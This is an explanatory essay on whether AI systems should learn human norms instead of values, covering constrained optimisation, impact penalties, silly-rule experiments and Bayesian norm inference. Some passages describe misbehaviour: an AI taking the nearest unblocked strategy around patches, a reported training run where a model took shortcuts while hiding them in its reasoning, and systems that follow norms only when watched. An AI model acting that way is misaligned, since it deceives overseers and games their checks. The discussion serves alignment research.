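| 10 | 70 | 0 |
| 100 | 700 | −9,000 |

A robot that maximises 7*x* will use all the bleach it can get. With 100 capfuls, its formula predicts a result of 700, but the actual result is −9,000. If only 7 capfuls had been available, the actual result would have been 21. The damage comes from combining a slightly wrong formula with a wide range of options, and a more capable system has more options, many of them unlike anything people have tried.

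Suppose the household has a norm against using more than 3 capfuls. A robot whose estimate is still 7*x* but who follows the norm uses 3 and produces 21. The household gets 4 less than the possible 25 but avoids the disaster. The robot doesn't need to know about the fumes, because the norm limits it to amounts that people have used before, where its estimate is accurate.

Someone who favours learning values could reply that the robot was too sure of its formula. Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* summarises another of Shah's posts, about a machine that considers many possible reward functions and updates their probabilities as people give it feedback. If the robot gave even odds to the straight line and the true curve, it would maximise 8.5*x* − 0.5*x*². It would then use 8.5 capfuls, worth 12.75, which is worse than following the norm but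 hurts nobody. If it gave the true curve only one chance in ten, it would use 36.5 capfuls, worth about −967. If the true curve were not among its candidates, uncertainty might not help. The newsletter concedes that in practice the candidates probably won't include the true reward function.

### Norms as limits on violations

It is too simple to sort policies into those that break a norm and those that never do, because even a careful robot sometimes scuffs a chair. A more practical version counts violations. For each kind of violation *i*, a cost function C*ᵢ* might add 1 whenever the robot commits it. J*ᵢ*(π) is then the total that the robot can expect to run up under policy π, and *dᵢ* is the limit. The permitted policies are

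N = {π : J*ᵢ*(π) ≤ *dᵢ* for every *i*},

and the robot looks for the policy in N with the highest task reward J(π). The limit might be zero for opening bedroom drawers and two a month for scuffing chairs. Mathematicians call this a constrained Markov decision process, and they had studied it for decades before anyone applied it to social norms.

A neural network might learn too many policies to list, so the best permitted one can't be found by comparing them all. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained networks to stay close to a limit on violations throughout training. The machine improves its policy in small steps, because its estimates are reliable only near the current policy. At each step it acts for a while, records its rewards and violations, and estimates how a slight change to the policy would affect both. It then makes the change that should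 raise the reward most while keeping violations under the limit. If an error takes it over the limit and no small step can satisfy the limit again, it makes a change aimed only at reducing violations.

Achiam and colleagues proved that after each such step the violations exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ caps the size of the step, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later violations count for less. ε is the largest change in expected violations that the new policy's choice of action makes in any one situation. The guarantee can be loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it allows an excess of about 1,400 times ε.

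The simulated robots did much better. In one task, they earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. Achiam and colleagues also tried the simpler method of subtracting a fixed penalty for violations. With a penalty weight of 1, a four-legged robot repeatedly left the safe area. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Constrained policy optimisation found a suitable weight automatically and kept violations near the allowed limit.

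This partly answers the worry that a designer has to guess how large a penalty a robot should get for breaking a vase. The designer instead chooses a limit, which is usually easier to judge, since most households could say how many broken plates a year they would tolerate. Researchers are still working on better methods of this kind, including *CSPO* (2026) and *SGPC* (2026).

The definition itself is a problem for catastrophes, however, because its limits apply to averages. If a disaster counts as one violation and the limit is 0.01, a policy with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is permitted. Lowering the limit to zero would exclude that policy, but might also exclude every useful one, since almost anything a powerful system does carries some tiny risk. Achiam and colleagues also wrote their cost functions by hand, whereas a norm-following machine would have to learn them from people.

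### Soft limits and hard optimisation

Shah thought that norms fit poorly with the way researchers build AI. Machine learning mostly works by maximizing a chosen quantity. Norms are more like soft constraints. They don't provide a quantity to maximize, and people accept breaches for good reasons. A flatmate who objects to noise after eleven will accept a pump running at midnight if a pipe has burst. A fixed limit allows no such exceptions unless somebody has written them into the cost function.

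People also rarely go as close to a limit as they can. In all the experiments by Achiam and colleagues, training drove the constrained quantity almost exactly to its limit. This was a success by the method's standard, since leaving any of the allowance unused would have meant less reward. But a flatmate who ran a drill until one minute to eleven every night would soon get complaints, even though the agreed rule allows it. A robot that maximises its task reward within the norms will behave like this flatmate unless it also learns that people expect some restraint.

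### Defining what not to do, or learning it

Two older proposals also restrict an AI system without teaching it everything people value. An *impact penalty* takes points off for large changes to the world. *Towards a new impact measure* describes one called attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. A robot that burned down the kitchen could no longer cook, wash up or make tea, so it would receive a large penalty even if nobody had given it a rule about fire.

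*Mild optimisation* means looking for a good plan without searching for the most extreme one. For example, a mild version of the bleach robot could stop at the first amount it scores at 30. It would use about 4.3 capfuls, actually worth 24.5, and do better than the robot that follows the norm. But if its designer had set the target at 300, it would use about 43 capfuls, actually worth roughly −1,400.

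Shah argued that both proposals differ from norm following because they try to *define* what not to do instead of learning it. A commenter on his post disagreed, granting that an early impact measure named things for the AI to leave alone, but saying that attainable utility preservation only describes how an agent should relate to its surroundings, by staying passive about significant changes in power. The commenter argued that if this counts as defining what not to do, then so does norm learning, because somebody has to specify how the machine learns. The commenter also said that Shah's description didn't fit mild optimisation, which is about how hard a machine searches.

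Shah replied that he had mostly meant these restrictions are not learned. He was tempted to add that their effects come from researchers' brains rather than from experience of the world, but admitted this was not quite right, since the size of a penalty can depend on what the world is like.

The commenter was right about the word "define", but the two approaches need different information. An impact penalty doesn't depend on knowing what people approve of, so it could still limit the damage if a machine had learned the wrong norms. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a large change that everybody wants from one that nobody wants. A reader of *Towards a new impact measure* doubted that the agent could do anything useful, and pointed out that a penalty that blocked every action would satisfy nearly all the proposed criteria for a good measure. A robot that knew the local norms would have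 fewer such problems. It could make the large changes needed to clear out a flooded cellar and still leave a neighbour's fence alone.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment Newsletter called norm following a weaker standard than ambitious value learning and predicted more problems as a result. One of them is that a system prevented from doing a harmful thing may do something very similar. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the alignment theory website Arbital, imagines an AI that maximises human happiness. Its programmers patch each harmful plan, but each patch works only until the AI becomes capable enough to notice another option. The AI begins by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish. Once it is clever enough to think of giving people heroin, its programmers penalise this, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, and it starts to research a new one.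 Later it considers paying people to administer heroin, and then running an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily.

The system can choose something close to a forbidden behaviour without being perverse or resenting the rules. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the forbidden behaviour probably scored highly on the AI's own measure. A very similar option is therefore likely to score highly too.

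The same failure can happen with the bleach robot. Suppose a shop starts selling a new disinfectant that is as strong as bleach and gives off the same fumes. If the robot uses *x* capfuls of bleach and *y* of the new product, the true worth is 10(*x* + *y*) − (*x* + *y*)², while the robot's estimate is 7(*x* + *y*). The household's norm limits *x* to 3, but no norm limits *y* because nobody has used the product. The robot therefore uses 3 capfuls of bleach and 97 of the new disinfectant, for an estimated worth of 700 and a true worth of −9,000. It has broken no norm, and the household is no better off than it would be without one.

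Google saw a mild real case of this in a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model came to mention its shortcuts less often and to take more of them without saying so, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Training had discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, and the closest alternative was to take them without mentioning them.

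Arbital lists three conditions under which this problem should recur: the system searches for whatever serves its goal, it has too many options for anyone to survey, and its designers cannot state exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition, because a designer can forbid the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent. The real world meets the second and third conditions almost everywhere, so the replies mostly concern whether a system that follows norms would meet the first.

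Paul Christiano, commenting on the article, thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise one thing and then patch it with penalties, since that approach "looks totally doomed". Shah argued at the end of his series that no theorem forces an intelligent system to pursue goals in this dangerous way, although people may well build ones that do. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, likewise argued that rational agents need not maximise a single utility function. They proposed having many AI systems, each following standards suited to its role. A cleaning system of this kind would have no reason to look for ways around the bleach rule. This is a good reply if developers build such systems, but the norm-following formula above still includes a maximiser, which searches the permitted policies for the one with the highest reward.

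Another reply is that a norm learner could treat as permitted only the kinds of behaviour it had seen people accept. This would follow Arbital's recommendation that AI systems choose from conservative categories of approved actions, instead of from everything nobody has forbidden. The new disinfectant would stay in the cupboard until somebody approved it, and the robot would produce 21 as before. This seems to be the safer reading of Shah's proposal, but it goes well beyond a list of things not to do. Children can learn not to litter without anyone approving in advance everything else they might do with a crisp packet.

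When a commenter asked Shah how worried he was, he said it was too early to tell. He thought nearest unblocked strategies were very likely if the norms were hard-coded and never changed, but that things might be fine if the norms evolved as fast as the world did. Hadfield also wants AI systems that adapt when a society's norms change. In the kitchen example, someone would smell the new disinfectant and object, and the robot would stop using it. This works well for harms that people notice early and can reverse. It helps little when the first use of an unblocked strategy is already a catastrophe, which is the kind of case Shah's claim is meant to cover.

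### Permitted acts with superhuman skill

A system could also do harm through the kind of behavior that people accept. One of Shah's commenters imagined a society with a strong norm that people may say whatever they like, and another that encourages them to be interesting. Among humans, these norms at most make conversation less dull. An AI might comply with both by finding a sequence of words that takes over the listener's brain and holds their interest at its maximum.

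Shah agreed that this could be a problem and grouped it with the new technologies that might force norms to change quickly. The discussion also included a milder, existing case, in which the media amplify controversy instead of truth.

Many norms don't limit how much of an activity is acceptable, because human ability used to limit it. People don't usually mind if a neighbour notices who comes and goes on the street. But a household robot with a camera could notice everyone, remember them for ten years and work out who is having an affair. The formula's cost function penalises types of act, such as opening a drawer or reading a letter, and gives zero to looking out of the window, however well the robot does it.

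A cautious norm learner could assume that people who accept an activity have accepted only its usual degree of effect. It would then treat a conversation that nobody could walk away from as unfamiliar, even though conversation is common. An impact penalty might also help, because a listener who can't stop listening has lost the ability to pursue almost any other goal. Neither remedy is simple, because people want superhuman skill at some permitted tasks, such as diagnosing cancer. The machine would have to tell which kinds of superhuman skill people welcome, and norms that developed among humans contain little information about that.

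### What the restrictions cost

Even in the kitchen, the household lost 4 out of 25 because of the norm. A more cautious machine gives up more, and Shah worried that norm-following systems might therefore lose out to less restrained ones. His example was a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *What was so great about Move 37* discusses the move as an example of creative AI behaviour, meaning a solution that no human had thought of. Shah thought the program would probably not have played it if its designers had trained it to follow human norms for Go.

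Whether a program that follows norms could have played Move 37 depends on what the norms restrict. The move was legal, so a program that avoided only forbidden moves could have played it, but one that kept to the kinds of moves experts had accepted would probably have missed it. The cautious kind of norm learner that best avoids nearest unblocked strategies therefore also loses the most novelty. There is no reason to accept that loss in Go, because the rules state exactly what counts as winning and a bad move hurts nobody. The loss seems well worth accepting for a system that designs new viruses in a laboratory.

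The company that runs the laboratory may see it differently if its rivals use unrestricted systems. Firms accept many costly rules when their competitors must obey them too, so enforcement would help, but it has to be hard to cheat. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied language model agents that compete with one another, for instance by marketing products on social media. They found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage.

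### Knowing a norm and following it

Everything so far depends on the machine following the norms it has learned. But a system can accurately predict what people would condemn and still do it. In the formula, an accurate estimate of J*ᵢ*(π) restrains the robot only if the robot must also keep it below *dᵢ*. A robot whose only goal was to finish early could use the same estimate to work out which violations its owner was likely to notice.

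People have this problem too, but most of them want to look good to people they respect. This usually doesn't feel like a calculation. They just feel that some things are not done. Nobody knows how to give a machine this motive reliably. Training it by grading its behaviour rewards what the graders see. The result may be a system that wants to follow norms or one that wants to appear to, and the two behave alike until the second is unobserved.

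Shah wanted safety research to teach machines what not to do, but language models have since learned much of this from ordinary training. Any recent model can explain that people are not supposed to break into other people's computers.

This suggests that Shah was wrong about which part is hard. For norms as familiar as the one against breaking in, the harder task is making a capable system follow them when they get in the way of its goal. The claim that an AI system that *follows* norms would avoid catastrophe could still be true.

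## Are norms easier to learn than values?

Language models have learned that people disapprove of breaking into computers because so many people have written about it. A household robot would also have to learn norms that nobody has written down, such as whether visitors to this flat take off their shoes. Shah expected this kind of learning to be easier than ambitious value learning, mainly because people manage it, which proves it can be done.

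### People learn norms from an early age

People start learning norms young. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes experiments in which three-year-olds protested with remarks like "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet did something differently from an adult. Six-year-olds gave something up to punish a person who had divided things unfairly between two others.

How much this should encourage engineers depends on how children learn norms. Many researchers think that evolution gave people mental mechanisms specifically for noticing that a norm exists, working out what it requires and wanting to comply. Heyes thinks that people inherit only general learning processes, which many species use for many purposes, and that children build the rest by interacting with the people around them. If Heyes is right, a machine that learns well in general might learn to follow norms from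 enough interaction with the right people. Otherwise, engineers may have to supply mechanisms that took evolution a very long time to produce. Heyes offers the theory as a hypothesis to be tested.

People are also good at guessing what others want. A host who sees a guest shivering will offer a blanket. So the same argument shows that narrow value learning is possible. It favours learning norms only over ambitious value learning, which people have not managed themselves.

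### Why behaviour does not reveal values

The proof that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person's values by a reward function R and use the word *planner*, p, for whatever turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and lapses. If the resulting behaviour is the policy π, then

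p(R) = π.

A machine that watches the person sees only π and has to work out both p and R. Suppose a flatmate eats crisps every night at midnight. Two explanations fit equally well:

- She loves crisps, and she always does what she likes best.
- She hates crisps, and she always does what she likes least.

The second explanation is absurd, but nothing she does could refute it. If she switched to chocolate, that could mean she hated chocolate even more. Any reward function fits her behaviour, because some planner would turn it into eating crisps at midnight. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the machine starts with a full description of what she would do in every situation. Whatever the machine did on her behalf, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

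When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, −p and −R. Another short explanation is that the flatmate wants exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the details of human error. For instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can change how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the minus signs add little length in any programming language that can express such simple operations briefly. They conjectured that the true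 explanation is longer.

The realistic difficulty is telling whether the flatmate enjoys her midnight crisps or wants to give them up and keeps failing. If she enjoys them, a helpful robot buys more, and if she wants to give them up, it stops buying them. No engineer would build a robot that believed she hated crisps and ate them out of perversity. Shah had worked on this problem, and in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020) he discussed having a machine learn people's biases, such as the tendency to care too little about the future, instead of assuming them. When he reposted Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* in his series, he asked whether a machine could learn biases and rewards together, and answered, "Not without more assumptions."

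Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational. A machine that assumed people mostly do what is good for them could rule out the perverse flatmate at once. It would need much subtler assumptions to decide about the crisps.

### What was the frown about?

People react when somebody breaks a norm, which seems to avoid this problem, but a single reaction can have several possible causes. Suppose the robot vacuums around the jigsaw at ten past eleven at night and its owner frowns. She may object to the noise or the risk to the jigsaw, or she may have just read an annoying message on her phone. More evidence would help here, unlike in the case of the crisps. If nobody frowns when a flatmate vacuums around the jigsaw at noon, but somebody frowns whenever anyone vacuums late at night,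 the noise is the likely cause.

However, the puzzle about minus signs returns when the robot has to interpret a frown. The household may dislike noise at night and frown at what it dislikes, or it may like noise at night and frown at what it likes. Both explanations fit every frown, so inferring norms also requires an assumption that the robot cannot get from observation.

It is fairly safe to assume that people frown at what they dislike, because they impose sanctions partly to get others to stop, and that only works if others can interpret the sanction. A flatmate who snacks at midnight has no comparable reason to make her snacking informative about her values. A robot learning norms also has less to explain, because it only has to predict its owner's frown, not work out whether she frowns because she values her sleep or because her parents brought her up to. And since a group's reactions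 are part of what makes something a norm, a complete record of them would come close to recording the norm, closer than any record of what a person eats comes to recording her values.

People also make mistakes when they enforce norms. If one neighbour complains because of a headache, the robot can discount the complaint by watching the other neighbours. A bias they all share is harder to detect. Suppose the neighbours complain about late-night noise only when it comes from the one foreign family in the building. They may have a stricter rule for foreigners, or a single rule that they enforce unfairly. Both explanations fit every complaint, so the robot faces the same problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

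The same reaction can also mean different things in different places. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* uses the word *metanorms* for informal rules about how to enforce other norms, and notes that these differ substantially between societies. A robot may therefore have to learn how people in a given place show disapproval before it can learn what they disapprove of.

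The norms that people follow most faithfully may draw the fewest sanctions, because they are rarely broken. Office workers almost never see a colleague reprimanded for arriving naked. A robot that relied on sanctions would find almost no evidence of this norm, while one that relied on behaviour might mistake wearing clothes for a common habit, like brushing teeth. Children seem to use both kinds of evidence. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* found that a group's actions influenced young children more than a disapproving reaction did.

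### Settled disputes and possible tests

Learning norms also avoids the task of combining many people's values, which economists call social choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list it among the known difficulties of aligning AI with preferences. It is difficult even when a machine knows everybody's preferences perfectly. Suppose three flatmates disagree about the spare room:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
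|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Study | Gym | Guest room |
| Ben | Gym | Guest room | Study |
| Carla | Guest room | Study | Gym |

Anna and Carla prefer a study to a gym. Anna and Ben prefer a gym to a guest room. But Ben and Carla prefer a guest room to a study, so whichever they choose, a majority would vote to replace it. A robot designed to satisfy the household would need some further principle, perhaps one that compares how strongly each person feels.

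An existing agreement about the room would spare the robot this problem, but the robot would then be following the result of whatever process produced the agreement, fair or not. Anna may have got the study she wanted because her name is on the lease. Some norms are hardly agreements at all. For example, none of the landlords in the 1972 study personally supported the reluctance to rent to unmarried couples. Where people are still arguing, the robot has no settled norm to learn.

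Shah also argued, on practical grounds, that researchers can check today whether a machine follows norms, because people already follow so many. A tester could leave the robot in a flat for a week, then ask the residents what they minded. Nobody could run a similar test on a utility function for human values, since much of what it would have to score lies outside anyone's experience. This is a strong point in favour of norms, because researchers can improve a method much faster when they can see it fail.

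These arguments give norms a clear advantage over ambitious value learning, but a smaller one over narrow value learning. For example, a robot can ask its owner whether she likes the windows open, and she will probably know.

### Rules that nobody could deduce

One argument against norms being easier to learn is that there are many of them and people can state only a few. Heyes gives the example of how much eye contact to make with superiors, subordinates and equals. A reader of Shah's post suggested starting from written laws, but also described a robot that lets someone burn to death because it isn't allowed to enter a home uninvited. Shah agreed that laws were only a starting point, and that machines would have to infer the rest from behaviour and speech. Norms also vary within large groups and change over time, so a machine has to work out whose norms apply before it can use what it has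 learned.

Some norms serve no obvious purpose, so a machine that understood human welfare might not be able to deduce them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) defined a *silly rule* as one that brings no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person follows it. Dress codes are an example. They stressed that such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them.

Their main illustration comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the arrows warm unless they are in storage. On nine hunting trips the men carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of the game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with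 the rest of the village.

A machine that learned arrow-making through inverse reinforcement learning might well infer that the purpose was to hit animals. It would then break the community's rules by leaving out the smoked feathers, which do nothing for the arrow's flight.

### Why a group might benefit from silly rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought silly rules were common because people can use them to tell whether a group still enforces its important rules. They tested this in simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents meet, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider then breaks a rule unless the bystander is a *punisher*, an agent who always punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if the outsider doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains or loses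 nothing either way.

If θ is the share of punishers, the victim of an important interaction can expect to gain θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1, so ignoring costs, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the agents are punishers. The agents don't know θ, so they estimate it as α / (α + β), where α counts punishers and β counts non-punishers. Each count starts at a value that represents earlier experience. An agent who decides that membership isn't worthwhile leaves the group permanently.

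In a settled group with θ = 0.6, the agents' counts of punishers and non-punishers started at 30 and 20, so meeting one non-punisher lowered the estimate only to 30/51, or about 0.59. To shock the agents' confidence, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started the counts at 1.2 and 0.8. This kept the estimate at 0.6, but meeting one non-punisher would now lower it to 0.4. A few chance meetings with non-punishers could therefore drive agents out of a group that was worth staying in.

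Silly rules protect against this because they let agents observe more bystanders without risking a loss as a victim. The *density* d is the share of interactions that fall under silly rules. These interactions are added to the important ones, so at a density of 0.9 an agent sees ten bystanders for every important interaction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if enforcement causes no loss, agents lose almost nothing through ignorance as the density approaches 1. An agent could take part in 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding whether to stay, and on average only √(1 − d) of them would be important. At a density of 0.9999, the agent would see 100 bystanders, with about a 1% chance of having an important interaction.

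The simulations covered 1,000 groups for each setting. After the shock to confidence, and when enforcement was a small burden, about 75% of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members first. In another version, the true share of punishers also fell to 0.4, so agents were better off leaving. Most of the dense groups then broke up within a few time steps, much faster than the others.

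The result depends on how much punishers lose by showing, in every interaction, that they are ready to punish. If they lose 0.02 each time and the density of silly rules is 0.9, they lose 0.2 for every important interaction, as much as a victim expects to gain from one when θ is 0.6. Among settled groups, where agents had little left to learn, those with a high density of silly rules collapsed rapidly when the loss was 0.02, while those with the fewest silly rules kept their size.

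The simulation supports the idea that silly rules help members see whether a group enforces its rules. It doesn't show that silly rules help a newcomer learn what the rules are, because all the agents knew every rule from the start.

### Learning from punishment

In a later experiment, agents had to learn what not to do. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks by trial and error in a simple video game. Eight agents at a time wander and eat berries, which are worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds is poisonous. The poison takes effect after 100 time steps and reduces the value of each further berry to 1 point. By then the agent has eaten so many other berries that it is hard to tell which kind was poisonous. Agents can also zap each other with a beam, which takes 20 points from the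 attacker and 35 from the target.

Some populations played without taboos. In others, an agent that ate the poisonous berry looked a different colour to the other agents, and any agent that zapped it gained 15 points instead of losing 20. A third set also had the same taboo on a harmless berry.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when eating it was taboo, because punishment followed the mistake sooner than the poison's effects did. They avoided it even better when a harmless berry was also taboo (the "silly rule"). In a longer version of the paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared the groups' total rewards, including losses from punishment. The populations with the silly rule did significantly better in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods,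 although the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after a correction for making ten comparisons. The advantage did not last to the end of training.

The agents learned to punish before they learned to comply. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so the silly rule gave them extra practice at punishing. Complying, by contrast, requires an agent to recognise a particular berry. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. Among those that also had the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which is weak enough that it could be chance. When Köster and colleagues put single agents in an empty room with one berry or one offender, those trained with the silly rule were better at avoiding the poison and quicker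 to punish.

The agents could not see their own colour, so they had to infer from being zapped which berry was taboo. They solved this problem, which resembles the robot's problem with the frown. But the first fifth of training alone took 200 million time steps, and no household would let a robot make mistakes for that long. The experimenters had also chosen the taboos, marked every offender automatically and rewarded agents for punishing them. People have to notice violations themselves, and they sometimes disagree about whether one occurred.

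A machine that knew how every berry affected an agent's health could have deduced the taboo on the poisonous one, but not which of the 23 harmless kinds was also forbidden. Silly rules give a newcomer more enforcement to watch, but the newcomer has to learn each rule separately. Twenty arbitrary customs that could each go either way have about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations. Twenty suitable observations would be enough to find the right combination, but knowing nineteen of the customs would not help with the twentieth.

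A learner that treats all rules alike will also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that silly rules can vary between places for no reason, while important ones are likely to vary only when something causes them to. When a machine can't follow every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. But they also asked what would happen if many machines ignored silly rules. If self-driving cars did this, for instance, people who shared the roads with them might see less evidence that anyone still enforced the important rules.

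### Copying pointless actions

Children learn rules they could not deduce partly by copying adults, even when an action seems to achieve nothing. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment by Horner and Whiten in which chimpanzees and children aged three and four watched someone perform a task with unnecessary steps. The chimpanzees skipped a step when they could see it had no effect, but the children copied it anyway. Psychologists call this *overimitation*. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times after a demonstration. Adults copy pointless steps even more faithfully than preschool children, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, so overimitation is not just a childish mistake.

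Children copy adults selectively, which helps them learn norms because copying everything would include each adult's errors and personal quirks. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review, reports that children copy fewer pointless actions if the experimenter leaves the room after the demonstration, and may stop completely once the experimenter says the session is over. They are also less likely to copy another child, unless the situation looks like play. If children copied only because they thought the actions were necessary, who was in the room should not matter. Some researchers conclude that children treat the demonstration as a norm. The review notes, however, that these findings come from Western, industrialised societies.

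Children also distinguish a convention from one person's taste. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half chose items for a pretend tea party, and then another person recommended different ones. Whether that person was an adult or a child, the children switched more often when the person presented the recommendation as what the group always does than as a personal preference, but they followed the convention only 28% of the time. In *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms*, Oláh and Király (2019) showed 45 three-year-olds videos of two adults, one of whom used tools in unconventional ways. When both adults then demonstrated how to build a tower, the children were more willing to copy the one who had used tools conventionally.

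A simpler explanation is that people assume pointless steps are necessary, as they often do with an unfamiliar machine. This may be why, in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied pointless actions almost indiscriminately, without any social interaction. Both explanations could be partly right. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind people equally at first, and favoured the kind ones only after they learned of another way to do the task.

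Whichever explanation is right, people come to a new group ready to copy what they don't understand, and they use clues about who is typical of the group and when its rules apply. A machine that learns only from success at a task would, like the chimpanzees, skip any step that made no difference to the result. If it made arrows for the Awá, it would leave the feathers unsmoked. Language models begin by imitating human text, which may make them more like the children, but much of their later training rewards them for completing tasks.

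## How can a machine infer a norm from behaviour?

When people don't do something, a norm may be stopping them, or they may not want to do it. A machine that learns norms by watching people has to tell these cases apart. Researchers proposed several ways to do this between 2018 and 2024, and most of them use the same kind of calculation.

### What people give up

Suppose a robot arrives in a new town and sees a lawn in front of the station. It starts out 10% confident that "keep off the grass" is a norm here. Without such a norm, 80% of people would cut across, because the lawn lies between the street and the platforms. With the norm, 10% would still cross. The robot then watches four people, who all walk around the lawn.

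Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability it gave to what happened, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Four people in a row would avoid the grass with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 if there were no norm, and 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 if there were one. The robot's new confidence in the norm is

(0.1 × 0.6561) / (0.1 × 0.6561 + 0.9 × 0.0016) ≈ 0.98.

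If the lawn were on the far side of the car park, only 20% of people would cross it even if nobody minded. Four people would then avoid it with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 without any norm, so the robot's confidence would rise only to about 0.15. It would have to watch about 50 people avoid this lawn to become as confident as it was after watching four people at the station. The strength of the evidence depends on the benefit people give up by avoiding the lawn, which is a short cut at the station but almost nothing behind the car park.

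The calculation also allows for exceptions. If a fifth person cuts across the station lawn, the robot's confidence falls only from 0.98 to 0.85, because one person in ten would do that even if there were a norm against it.

To infer this much, the robot needed a candidate norm to test, a starting probability for it, and guesses about how often people break norms and what they would do if this one did not exist. The last guess depends on what people want, so inferring norms still requires learning something about preferences. Here the robot needed to know only that travellers like short routes, which is narrow value learning at most.

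The robot also compared only two explanations. If the lawn were waterlogged, people would avoid it whether or not there was a rule, and the robot would wrongly attribute this to a norm. To rule out mud, it could watch on a dry day or see whether anyone objects when somebody crosses.

### The unbroken vase

A robot may be able to learn something about a norm before it has seen anyone act. Shah suggested in his post that a clean carpet is a sign of a norm against walking on it in muddy shoes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example in which a robot can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet looks untrodden, people must have avoided it.

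Such evidence gets stronger over time. Suppose that someone who didn't care about a vase in the hallway would have a 5% chance of knocking it over each day. The vase would then have a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of surviving 100 days. If someone who did care would have a 0.1% chance of knocking it over each day, it would have about a 90% chance of surviving. The vase is therefore about 150 times more likely to survive 100 days if the person cares about it.

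Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The robot sees a room once, in the state *s*₀ in which it finds it. It assumes that a person called Alice has been acting there for some number of steps. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features of the room, such as the number of broken vases, and the robot has to find the weights, θ. It assumes that she acts almost at random when little is at stake but nearly always picks the best action when a lot is. For any θ, it can then work out how likely each possible past was, and add up the pasts that end in the room as it is now:

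p(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over all pasts that end in *s*₀.

The algorithm adjusts θ step by step to maximize this probability. It then adds Alice's inferred weights to the reward for the robot's own task, and the robot plans with the total.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated rooms. In one, Alice told the robot to go to a purple door but forgot to mention the vase in the way. A robot that followed only the instruction walked through the vase, while a robot with the inferred weights went around it. In another room, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket near some apple trees and started picking apples.

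They also compared the method with two impact penalties. The first penalised any change in the room's features. In a room with a moving toy train, it led the robot to break the train immediately to stop it moving. The second penalised the robot for making states of the room harder to reach, and it protected both the vase and the train. In a further test, the robot's instructions mentioned only the door. Neither penalty let it put a fresh battery in the train, because using up a battery counted as damage. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences delivered the battery. It inferred that she wanted the train to run, because one battery was already gone and the train was running.

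The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a chance to break it, so the unbroken vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to pass the vase, and left it alone.

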